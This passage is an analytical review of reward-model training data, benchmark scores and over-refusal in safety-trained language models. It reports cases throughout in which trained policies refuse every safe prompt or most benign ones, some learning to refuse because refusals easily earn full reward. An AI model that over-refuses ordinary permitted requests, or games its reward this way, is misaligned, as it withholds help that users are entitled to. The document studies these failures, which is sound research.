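Li and colleagues compared their settings on RewardBench's Safety category, the same test they used for their main result. Labelling with five rules scored 94.9%, while three rules and ten rules both scored 93.9%. The peak at five looks more like chance than a real optimum.

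How the items are weighted also affects which version scores highest. Under RewardBench's weighting, the four-pass version scores 1.4 points higher than the starting model. If should-refuse and should-respond accuracy counted equally, it would score 93.1%, below both the starting model (93.6%) and the two-pass version (94.7%). A developer who selects on the published Safety score will tend to trade accuracy on should-respond items for accuracy on should-refuse items.

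Developers who look only at safety results can also overlook damage to other abilities. One pass over 2,000 rule-labelled pairs gave the same Safety score as two passes over 1,000 (95.1%), and the model preferred answers over refusals for more of the safe requests (95.2%). But its Chat score was 81.6%, 15 points below the starting model, or about 54 more errors on easy comparisons.

Even a real change in the Safety score may not come from safety data. RewardBench's maintainers warned Liu, Zeng and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie subset might overlap with the benchmark. The developers removed those pairs and retrained without changing the safety pairs. Safety rose from 90.6% to 92.7% for the Llama model and from 92.0% to 93.0% for the Gemma model. According to subset scores listed by Li and colleagues, most of the Llama model's rise came from the Do Not Answer subset, which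 went from 67.6% to 77.2%.

After releasing their models, the Skywork developers filtered the data further, and the new versions scored 96.8% overall on RewardBench. They didn't release those versions at the time, partly because they couldn't tell whether such high scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. Malik and colleagues raised a similar worry about outside models in general, writing of potential "metric capture" of the first RewardBench.

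Liu, Zeng and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. They also found that gains on RewardBench from about 80% to above 90% often didn't carry over to newer benchmarks. Their smallest second-generation model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2% on RewardBench, while a 27-billion-parameter model called LDL-Reward-Gemma scored 95.0%. Averaged over the other six benchmarks they used, the smaller model scored higher, 68.6% to 67.0%.

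## What happens to the language model trained against the reward

Developers can teach a policy to refuse through example answers in supervised fine-tuning, through the pairs that train the reward model, or through the mix of harmful and safe prompts in reinforcement learning. Most published comparisons change more than one of these at once, so a policy that refuses too much is not in itself evidence of a fault in the reward data. The most useful case is the one at OpenAI that Mu and colleagues describe, because they traced a known fault in the pairs to the finished policy, fixed it, and trained enough partial versions to separate some of the causes.

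### A policy that refused every safe prompt

For the safety part of the reward data, OpenAI's annotators had 2,679 requests that the assistant should flatly refuse, 2,679 that it should answer, and 513 about self-harm that it should refuse more gently. They collected four answers to each request and rated them from 1 to 7. Their instructions called for varied answers but didn't specify how many of the safe requests should have a refusal among the bad answers, and only a third did. As a result, there were three well-rated refusals for every badly rated one, which is about the ratio to be expected from the prompt counts.

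The first policy trained against this reward model refused every safe request in the test set, even though refusals scored only about as high as helpful answers. It also had a perfect safety score, and the team discovered the problem only after the reinforcement learning run ended.

Near-equal average scores look too mild to explain a refusal rate of 100%, but reinforcement learning can magnify a small difference. Suppose every refusal scores $d$ points above every other answer to a prompt. Under the KL-penalised objective, a policy that started with refusal rate $p_0$ ends at the rate $p$ given by

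$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{d/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Malik and colleagues used for RewardBench 2, scoring refusals 0.25 higher than other answers multiplies the odds of refusing by 148, which raises a 5% refusal rate to 89%. If refusals score 0.25 lower, the rate drops from 5% to below 0.1%. When refusals and other answers score about the same on average, the outcome depends on small differences that don't show up in the average.

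A tie between the scores for refusing and answering might favour refusal for other reasons. A stock apology gets much the same score every time, while the policy's attempts at a helpful answer are sometimes wrong or incomplete. Refusing was also clearly the best choice on the harmful prompts, and the policy may have learned to refuse safe ones too, where the reward did little to discourage it. Mu and colleagues say only that near-equal scores make the reward easier to exploit.

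They repaired the data by replacing one imperfect answer to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. This would bring the ratio of good to bad refusals close to one to one, and the log-ratio from 1.10 to roughly zero. Because they swapped answers instead of adding them, safety data still made up about 1% of the total. The policy trained against the new reward model no longer refused everything, which is good evidence that the balance of good and bad refusals mattered, not just the amount of safety data.

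### Over-refusal after the repair

The repaired policy still refused too often. The table compares it with a policy trained only for helpfulness and with one whose reward included written rules. "Not unsafe" is the percentage of answers without disallowed content, and "not over-refusing" is the percentage of safe requests that the policy didn't refuse.

| Large policy | Not unsafe, human evaluation | Not over-refusing, human evaluation | Not unsafe, internal prompts | Not over-refusing, internal prompts | Not over-refusing, XSTest |
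|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64 | 98.13 | 86.98 | 97.84 | 99.5 |
| Human data, repaired | 100.00 | 84.70 | 99.04 | 84.40 | 95.5 |
| Rules | 97.27 | 97.01 | 93.95 | 94.95 | 99.5 |

The human-data policy refused safe requests about 13 percentage points more often than the helpful-only policy, both in the human evaluation and on OpenAI's internal prompts, but only 4 points more often on XSTest. A developer who tested over-refusal with XSTest alone would have measured less than a third of the difference found in the other two tests.

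The human evaluation is consistent with this. It had 283 safe requests, 198 from XSTest and the rest from WildChat, a collection of real conversations from which OpenAI had selected apparently unsafe prompts. If the human-data policy refused 4.5% of the XSTest requests, as in the automated test, it must have refused roughly 40% of the others to produce its overall refusal rate. So the over-refusals were probably concentrated among real requests that a moderation model had flagged but human evaluators judged acceptable.

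The helpful-only policy's 6% unsafe rate in the human evaluation may also understate how often it answered harmful prompts unsafely. The standard errors suggest that the "not unsafe" rate counts all the prompts, and only 70 of them were harmful. If all the unsafe answers were to those 70, the policy gave disallowed content on about a third of them. That agrees with its result on 790 unsafe WildChat prompts, where 31% of its answers were unsafe. The rates there were 4% for the rule-based policy and 0.2% for the human-data policy, so the human data did add some safety.

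### How the rules enter the reward

The rules build on 21 simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, judges the user or complies with the request. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each relevant statement is true. A weighted sum of these and a few combined features is added to the ordinary reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

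To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each safety prompt. For a harmful request these might be an ideal refusal, two clumsy or preachy refusals, and an answer with the disallowed content. They then minimised a hinge loss,

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\big),$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it stops pushing at that point, so surplus refusal pairs that already have the right ranking add nothing.

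Each type of request also has its own features, so refusing a safe request directly lowers the total reward. The reward model doesn't have to learn from pairs which requests are safe, because an automatic system sorts the prompts. Human annotators gave a different label to about 10% of the requests that this system marked for flat refusal, so the rules may have rewarded some over-refusals too.

The grader errs mainly on safe requests. With the smallest grader, a flawed answer outscored the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on safe requests and 5% of comparisons on requests that call for a flat refusal. With the largest, the rates were 1.5% and 0.3%. Policies trained with larger graders over-refused less, while their safety stayed about the same.

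### Separating the reward from the supervised examples

The human-data and helpful-only policies differ in their supervised examples, their reward data and their prompts. The smaller policies in the next table allow better comparisons. Reinforcement learning included safety prompts for all of them except the helpful-only one.

| Medium policy | Supervised safety examples | Reward | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing |
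|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | None | Helpfulness | 84.9 | 95.6 |
| Examples without rules | Synthetic | Helpfulness | 89.2 | 95.6 |
| Rules without examples | None | Helpfulness and rules | 95.8 | 88.8 |
| Rules and examples | Synthetic | Helpfulness and rules | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| Human data | Human | Helpfulness and human pairs | 99.3 | 75.3 |
| Human data and rules | Human | Helpfulness, human pairs and rules | 96.2 | 91.7 |

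(The paper's appendix seems to print the last two column headings the wrong way round. Read as printed, the human-data policy would be unusually unsafe and almost never over-refuse, which contradicts the main text. The table here swaps the headings back and omits two rows, for policies trained on outdated safety data, that match the text only as printed.)

Adding the rules to the human-data reward, with the rest of the training unchanged, reduced over-refusal from 24.7% to 8.3% but increased unsafe answers from 0.7% to 3.8%. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the reward itself caused most of the over-refusal.

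When the reward included the rules, leaving the synthetic examples out of supervised training raised over-refusal from 6.3% to 11.2%. Those examples include good answers to borderline safe requests as well as good refusals, so safety data in supervised training does not necessarily make a policy more cautious.

The human-data policy refused 11.3% of safe requests after supervised training and 24.7% by the end of reinforcement learning. With the rules and their synthetic examples, the rate fell from 10.0% to 6.3% over the same period.

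In another run, Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 completions, about 2% of the full set, but kept all the safety prompts. Even with so little safety data, the share of safe requests the policy refused rose from 3.3% before reinforcement learning to 28.5% after it. They suggest that so few examples couldn't teach the reward model the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse.

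### Changing the reward and keeping the prompts

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a still simpler comparison. The developers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on harmful prompts alone, using two different rewards. The first gave 1 for any response that their safety classifier judged safe and 0 for anything else. The second started from a reward model's helpfulness score $h$ and put a ceiling on refusals and unsafe answers:

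$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, h) & \text{if the response is unsafe},\\ \min(-5, h) & \text{if it is a refusal},\\ h & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

| Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning | Safe, judged by a larger Qwen model | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Safety-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Reward with a refusal penalty | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |

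The safety-only policy refused 96.6% of the test set, which had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. There is no separate refusal rate for each type, but even if the policy refused every harmful prompt, it must have refused at least 64% of the benign ones. The prompts were the same for both policies, so the difference in refusals came from the reward.

The second reward penalises refusals of harmful requests too, which teaches the policy to answer them in some harmless way. Safety falls by 2 points when judged by WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, but by 13 when judged by the larger Qwen model.

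OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) had already described a similar design, in which a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer gets little. Even on a harmful request, the policy therefore gets more reward for offering a safe alternative than for a bare refusal.

The trade-off remains even when the reward covers both harmful and harmless requests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the judge in Beam's safety training scored responses to both, but reinforcement learning still raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, both in relative terms. The developers saw this pattern repeatedly. A later training stage reversed about half of the increase in refusals and most of the drop in compliance, leaving a net gain of about 4% on harmful requests and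 a net loss of 1% or 2% on harmless ones.

In early versions of Beam, increasing model size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters on the same data also cut over-refusal by 48.7%, while performance on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Similarly, conflicting data harmed larger reward models less.

### Changing the prompts

In reinforcement learning, the share of prompts on which refusal is rewarded also affects what the policy learns. OpenAI's default was one safe prompt for each prompt that should be flatly refused. When Mu and colleagues varied this ratio while keeping the reward fixed, they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Training on more safety prompts of both kinds at the same ratio raised safety and increased over-refusal only slightly.

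The extreme case is training on harmful prompts alone. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests.

The safety reward gave full marks to any answer whose worst score from a moderation system was below 0.1. A refusal met that standard, but so did a blank answer or a remark that cocktails are sweet. Refusals scored no higher than other harmless replies, but the policy learned to refuse because refusals were easy to produce and always earned full marks.

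Kim and colleagues' solution, TARS, mixes in safe prompts and scores the answers to them with a general reward model. In five runs with 2,000 prompts each, they set the share of harmful prompts at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A higher share made the policy safer, but it also refused more and reasoned more briefly. Adding safe prompts that sounded harmful reduced refusals without making the policy less safe.

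Using the general reward model on the harmful prompts as well gave a similar trade-off over a narrower range. So a developer can prevent the collapse either by changing the prompts or by making the reward distinguish a useful answer from an empty one. The Qwen result supports this, since the second reward used there prevented blanket refusal without any safe prompts.

With supervised fine-tuning or DPO on the same five prompt mixtures, the share of harmful prompts made little difference to safety, whereas it mattered much more in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO learn from a fixed set of answers, while in reinforcement learning a policy that refuses slightly more often gets more reward for it, which leads it to refuse even more.

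TARS didn't eliminate over-refusal. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, report that it refuses more safe requests than their new model, SEAR, which earns reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning as long as the final answer is safe. In an early version, they rewarded harmful reasoning only on harmful prompts, but the model's reasoning on ordinary requests also became more harmful, and its answers to them became less helpful. Rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests could similarly make it refuse safe ones.

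### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta had faced the same tension in 2023 and trained separate reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons. Meta found the helpfulness comparisons especially useful for ranking pairs in which both answers were safe. Such pairs made up 47% of Meta's own safety comparisons.

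During reinforcement learning, Meta used one score or the other:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

This protects ordinary requests from an overcautious safety score, but on a tagged prompt helpfulness doesn't affect the reward. One of Meta's examples suggests the risk. Asked what "sex in a pan" (a dessert) tastes like, a version of the policy trained without safety data wrongly described a spicy Thai dish and got a safety score of 0.53. The version trained with the most safety data warned against sexual activities with a pan and got 0.92. If such a question had a safety tag, the warning would get the higher reward.

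Meta trained those versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, adding between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. As the share of safety data rose, average helpfulness scores stayed level but false refusals increased. With all the safety data included, the false refusal rate was only about 0.05% on ordinary requests, but it was much higher on a set of 210 borderline requests, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

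Meta's experiment with extra safety data probably isn't evidence about reward data, though it is often relevant to arguments about reward data. Meta describes the safety samples as part of the reinforcement learning stage, but it followed the supervised fine-tuning recipe, training the pretrained model for two passes over the data. The reward models only scored the finished policies, so the extra safety data most likely taught the policy directly, as example answers.

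### Supervised training on refusals

More recent experiments confirm that training on example answers can cause over-refusal without any reward model. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five language models on refusals alone. Three refused more than 80% of benign prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

Adding helpful examples restored some of the models' ability to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, but the right ratio depended on the model. With 95% helpful examples and 5% refusals, a model called ALLaM refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 17.7% of benign ones. At the same ratio, another model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts and 8.6% of benign ones.

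As in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, safe examples seem to work best when they closely resemble harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes adding checked benign counterparts to the training data of two models that had learned to refuse certain political requests. Over-refusal near the boundary fell by 48 points in one model and 53 in the other, while correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points.

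Preference training can also reduce a supervised model's refusals of benign prompts. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that, in a Hausa-language experiment, a model refused 40.5% of benign prompts after supervised training and 11.0% after DPO. It still refused every harmful prompt. However, the DPO stage did not reward fluent Hausa, so fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean better answers.

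### Preference pairs without a separate reward model

In DPO, an imbalance in the preference pairs can affect the policy directly, without a separate reward model. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed increasing amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples. More safety data didn't reliably make the policy safer, and its general abilities tended to decline. They call the result "over safe", but their main measures were safety scores and general benchmarks, neither of which measures how often the policy refuses safe requests.

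*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also found a trade-off between safety and helpfulness in agents trained with DPO on safety data, helpfulness data or both. A linear fit between the changes in safety and helpfulness explained 77% of the variation. Training on both kinds of data at once didn't avoid the trade-off, possibly because there was too little data.

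*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) reports refusal rates after DPO on only 465 pairs. Averaged over five training runs, the policy refused 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts and 40.8% of 1,319 benign prompts that resembled unsafe ones. It clearly distinguished between the two groups but made many errors on both. A program counted refusals by looking for typical refusal wording, so the counts don't show whether the remaining answers were safe or useful. The results also come from one small data set and don't show the effect of increasing its share of refusal pairs.

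The way Lyu and Rahmani labelled the pairs could account for some of the over-refusal. A language model first identified the topic of each request and whether it asked for a method or a series of steps. Fixed rules then determined which answer was labelled as better. If the topic was sensitive and the request asked for a method, a refusal always ranked above a substantive answer, whatever the user's purpose.

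A request for help removing a stalker's tracking app from a phone could easily meet both conditions, since privacy is one of the sensitive topics. The rules would then label a refusal as justified and a useful answer as harmful. A policy that learned to refuse such requests would be consistent with its training data.

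## Whether benchmark scores predict refusals after training

Training a policy costs far more than running a benchmark, so developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark scores. A benchmark records only which answer the reward model scored higher, but reinforcement learning also responds exponentially to the size of the difference.

### From reward margins to refusal rates

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability of each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

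$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward model scores every refusal of a prompt higher than every other answer by the same margin $m$ (negative if refusals score lower), training multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{m/\beta}$, as in the case of OpenAI's always-refusing policy. The table again uses $\beta = 0.05$.

| Margin $m$ for refusing | Odds multiplied by | Refusal rate, starting from 2% | Refusal rate, starting from 20% |
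|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.14 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 13% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 55 | 53% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 403 | 89% | 99% |

Two reward models can therefore have the same should-respond accuracy and produce policies that refuse at very different rates. Suppose both score the answer above the refusal by 0.1 on 90% of safe prompts, and the policy starts with a 2% chance of refusing any prompt. If the first model scores the refusal higher by 0.1 on the remaining prompts, the trained policy refuses 1.6% of all safe prompts. If the second scores it higher by 0.3, the policy refuses 9.2%. A third reward model gets only 70% of the prompts right but scores the refusal higher by just 0.01 on the rest. Its policy refuses 0.9% of safe prompts, the lowest rate of the three, even though the reward model has the lowest benchmark score.

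The final refusal rate also depends on which prompts the policy refuses before training. In practice, these are probably the same borderline requests that the reward model misjudges. If all of the policy's initial refusals fall on the 10% of prompts that the first reward model gets wrong, the refusal rate on those prompts rises from 20% to 65%, and the overall rate ends at 6.5% instead of 1.6%.

Among other simplifications, the formula ignores how scores vary within each group, whereas the exact solution favours a group's best answers over its average ones. If the scores of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, this variation adds $s^2/(2\beta)$ to their effective score. With $s = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, it adds 0.1, enough to cancel a refusal's lead of 0.1 over the average ordinary answer. A policy that never finds its best answers won't get this benefit.

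The scale of the rewards matters too, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Kim and Kumar trained SEAR with a KL coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, the formula gives a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 99.8% for a margin of only 0.01. This isn't a forecast for SEAR, because its training algorithm, GRPO, normally rescales rewards within each group of answers. Predicting a refusal rate from a margin therefore requires knowing both the KL penalty and how the training code normalises the scores.

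Finally, the formula treats every prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum. A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so learning to refuse requests for bomb recipes can make it refuse requests for cake recipes too. Developers also usually stop training long before the optimum.

Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that always scores the refusal highest leads to the same refusals whether the margin is 0.01 or 10. Benchmark accuracy also depends only on order, so it should predict refusals better for best-of-N sampling than for reinforcement learning, where the size of the margin also matters.

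### What the correlation studies measured

Five studies have compared reward models' benchmark accuracy with the quality of the policies trained on them. Malik and colleagues did this for their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, and Liu and colleagues did it for theirs, RM-Bench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had members of the public vote on the policies' answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used another reward model in place of human judgement.

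| Study | Reward models | Method | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven skill tasks | 0.87 (RewardBench 2) |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Average of nine tasks | Rough signal for poor models only |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | PPO | Maths, code and safety tasks | 0.55 (RM-Bench), 0.21 (RewardBench) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 (their own benchmark), negative (RewardBench) |
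| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Simulated reward | 0.75 (RewardBench) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Simulated reward | 0.64 (RewardBench) |
| Razin and colleagues | 7 | Policy gradient | Simulated reward | −0.28 (the policy's own answers) |

None of the five papers reports how often the policies refused safe requests. Liu and colleagues come closest because they included XSTest among their safety tasks, but they combined its results with those from ToxiGen, a test for hateful text, and then with those from mathematics and code.

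The highest correlation, 0.87, is the least relevant to refusals. It comes from two sets of maths problems, one set each for coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and following precise instructions, and a general chat test. Hardly any of these prompts give a model a reason to refuse, so the correlation is not direct evidence about over-refusal. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak model to write the 16 answers, because stronger models got so many right that the choice between answers revealed little about the reward model.

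### Good reward models are hard to tell apart

In the PPO runs, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the nine tasks. Scores in the Safety category did not predict that average any better. A reward model with a Safety score of 64.9% produced a policy that averaged 60.2, and one with 82.2% produced a policy that averaged 59.6. Malik and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, which makes it harder to see problems that appear late in training.

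A mismatch between the reward model and the policy made a much larger difference. The policy started from Tulu 3 8B after supervised training, which averaged 54.1. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different descendant of the same base model, had some of the highest benchmark scores, but policies trained with them averaged only 54.5 to 56.4. Training the reward model on Skywork pairs while giving the policy prompts from the Tulu mixture did less damage, with averages of 57.0 and 58.5. The Llama-based reward models did best in best-of-N sampling, so a developer who tested them only that way would have missed the problem.

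Malik and colleagues list original RewardBench scores for the same 17 reward models, and these scores have a correlation of 0.81 with the PPO results. The correlation falls to 0.14 without the worst reward model, one of three that scored badly after training on deliberately reversed labels. The benchmark can therefore be used to identify a broken reward model, but it barely helps in choosing between working ones.

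Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer in a DPO pair, and another picked at random became the rejected one. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

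Higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies. The policy trained with Skywork's Gemma-based reward model, which scored 91.4% on Chat Hard, was rated 1173, slightly below the 1178 of the model before training. The policy trained with ArmoRM, which scored 76.8% on Chat Hard, was rated 1189. Each rating is uncertain by about 10 points, so this pair alone is weak evidence, but four of the nine policies were rated lower than the model before training.

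Frick and colleagues' own benchmark had a higher correlation, 0.77. With nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many metrics on the same nine policies, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck.

The experiment by Frick and colleagues was very unlikely to detect a refusal problem because they removed unsafe prompts from the training set. How a reward model scores refusals affects the DPO pairs only when at least one of the 16 answers is a refusal.

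More recent work reports the same weak relationship. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that better RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with policy performance on one benchmark, where all the scores lay between 73% and 76%. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to 0.95. A reward model that picks an answer over a refusal for a bad reason, such as length, may pick the wrong one when the policy's refusals get longer.

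### Shared prompts can inflate the agreement

Another problem with RM-Bench's safety results is that the benchmark takes its should-respond prompts from XSTest, as RewardBench does, and Liu and colleagues then tested the policies on XSTest. A reward model that handles those prompts well will tend to score well on the benchmark and produce a policy that scores well on the test, even if the reward model is no better on other safe requests. For example, a developer could add training pairs about killing Python processes and improve both scores without changing how the policy treats a nurse's question about overdoses.

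Suppose general judgement, quirks specific to the prompts, and noise contribute equally to both the benchmark score and the policy test score. If both tests use the same prompts, the scores share general judgement and the prompt quirks, and their correlation is 0.67. If the policy test uses new prompts, the scores share only general judgement, and the correlation falls to 0.33.

Wen and colleagues found some evidence that benchmark scores predict a policy's behavior less well when the benchmark's prompts differ from those the policy is tested on. They measured both reward model accuracy and policy quality on RewardBench prompts, then had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the prompts used to measure accuracy. For PPO, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality weakened steadily as they reworded more prompts, though best-of-N sampling was less affected. Results from OpenAI's policies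 are consistent with this, since the human-data policy's extra over-refusal looked less than a third as large on XSTest as on the company's own prompts.

Uncertainty is a bigger weakness of the RM-Bench correlations than the overlap. The reported p-values, 0.07 for RM-Bench and 0.51 for RewardBench, are consistent with 12 data points, the number that four policies and three kinds of task would give. Only four of those points concern safety. With 12 points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.7 for RewardBench's correlation of 0.21, and from just below zero to 0.85 for RM-Bench's correlation of 0.55. These intervals share most of their range, so the difference between the benchmarks could easily be chance.

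### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues looked for a property of reward models that predicts training better than accuracy does. They proved that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks those answers perfectly. The time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power $-1/3$, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound 10 times larger.

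One experiment used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on each of seven reward signals. Five came from reward models trained on different mixes of answers. The other two were ArmoRM's own scores and a version with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83, with accuracy on the policy's own answers at −0.28, and with accuracy on other models' answers at −0.51.

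The negative figures are partly due to the study's design, because the two perfectly accurate signals also had the lowest variance. Accuracy still has value, since an average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, at 0.94, and inaccurate reward models were more likely to cause the true reward to fall again over longer runs.

The outcome was again a simulated reward, not a refusal rate, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. If refusals of a safe prompt lead other answers by $m$ and the policy refuses with probability $p$, the difference between the two groups contributes a variance of

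$$p(1-p)\,m^2.$$

With a margin of 0.3, the variance of the signal pushing a policy towards refusal is 0.0018 if the policy refuses 2% of the time and 0.0144, eight times as high, if it refuses 20%. A short training run might leave the first policy almost unchanged, although its optimum is a refusal rate of 89%, and make the second refuse nearly everything.

A reward model's effect on refusals depends on the policy being trained, and no benchmark of fixed answers can account for that. Razin and colleagues found a similar dependence for general quality when they tested four public reward models on several policies. The best reward model varied by policy and often wasn't the most accurate one.

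High variance isn't always good, because it makes the policy learn to over-refuse faster on safe prompts where the reward model prefers refusals.

### What each score can warn of

The aggregate Safety score is a poor warning of over-refusal because a reward model can score well and still often prefer refusing safe requests. A score of 95% on RewardBench means 37 errors among 740 items. If all 37 are on should-respond items, the model prefers the refusal on 15% of safe requests. At a score of 90%, that could be 30%. On RewardBench 2, even a perfect Safety score seems to set no limit on this rate. A very low aggregate score does show that something is wrong, but not whether to expect too many refusals or too few.

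A low score on the should-refuse items is a sign that the trained policy may refuse too little, because training against a reward model that prefers harmful answers to refusals will tend to make such answers more common. A high score is less reassuring, because many of the wrong answers come from uncensored models and are plainly harmful. A policy under training is more likely to produce a partial refusal that includes some dangerous detail, and few items test for that.

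Of the four types of items, only the should-respond items can directly indicate a risk of over-refusal. A low score on them deserves attention even when the aggregate score is high. If the reward model scores refusals higher on 30% or 40% of safe requests, training would make the policy over-refuse too, unless the score margins were small or the policy started out almost never refusing.

High should-respond scores are much weaker evidence of how a trained policy will behave. Many of the refusals in RewardBench's items are a single stock sentence, while a trained policy may learn to refuse politely and at length. Wen and colleagues found that the most informative test pairs for PPO had a chosen answer near the top of the quality range and a rejected one in the middle, probably because training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers. Telling a helpful answer from a one-line apology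 is easier than that. OpenAI's policy that refused every safe prompt also shows that a policy can learn to over-refuse when the reward model scores refusals and answers almost equally.

Chat Hard doesn't usefully predict either error, because its items don't pair refusals with answers. Wen and colleagues found a result that seems to contradict this when they compared accuracy in each RewardBench category with the policy's simulated reward on Safety prompts.

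| Accuracy measured on | Correlation with Safety reward, best-of-N | Correlation with Safety reward, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Chat Hard | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Code | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Chat | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Maths | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The Chat Hard score predicts the Safety outcome as well as the Safety score does. But all ten reward models started from the same language model and differed in how many training labels Wen and colleagues had reversed. Reversed labels make a reward model worse at everything, so any category that measures general quality will predict the rest. Upweighting refusal pairs may move the Safety and Chat Hard scores in opposite directions, a case this experiment doesn't include. The outcome also combines harmful and safe prompts, so a gain on one could hide a loss on the other.

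Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted human votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area. Applied to refusals, this would mean judging a reward model by the lower of its should-refuse and should-respond scores. Among the 2024 models, stablelm-2-12b-chat would then get 56.8% instead of its Safety score of 78.1%, and UltraRM-13b would get 39.2%. Nobody seems to have checked whether this minimum predicts refusals after training.

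### Scoring the policy's own answers

A better measure would use the policy that the developer intends to train. One could sample $k$ answers to a safe prompt from it, mark which ones are refusals, score them all with the reward model, and estimate the refusal rate at the optimum:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{refusals}} e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{r_i/\beta}}.$$

Estimating over-refusal after training from sampled answers to harmless prompts takes into account the margins, the spread of scores, the starting refusal rate and the strength of the penalty. The estimate needs many samples if refusals are rare. At a refusal rate of 2%, a sample of 16 answers has a 72% chance of containing no refusals, while a sample of 200 has a less than 2% chance. The same calculation on harmful prompts, counting harmful answers instead of refusals, would estimate under-refusal.

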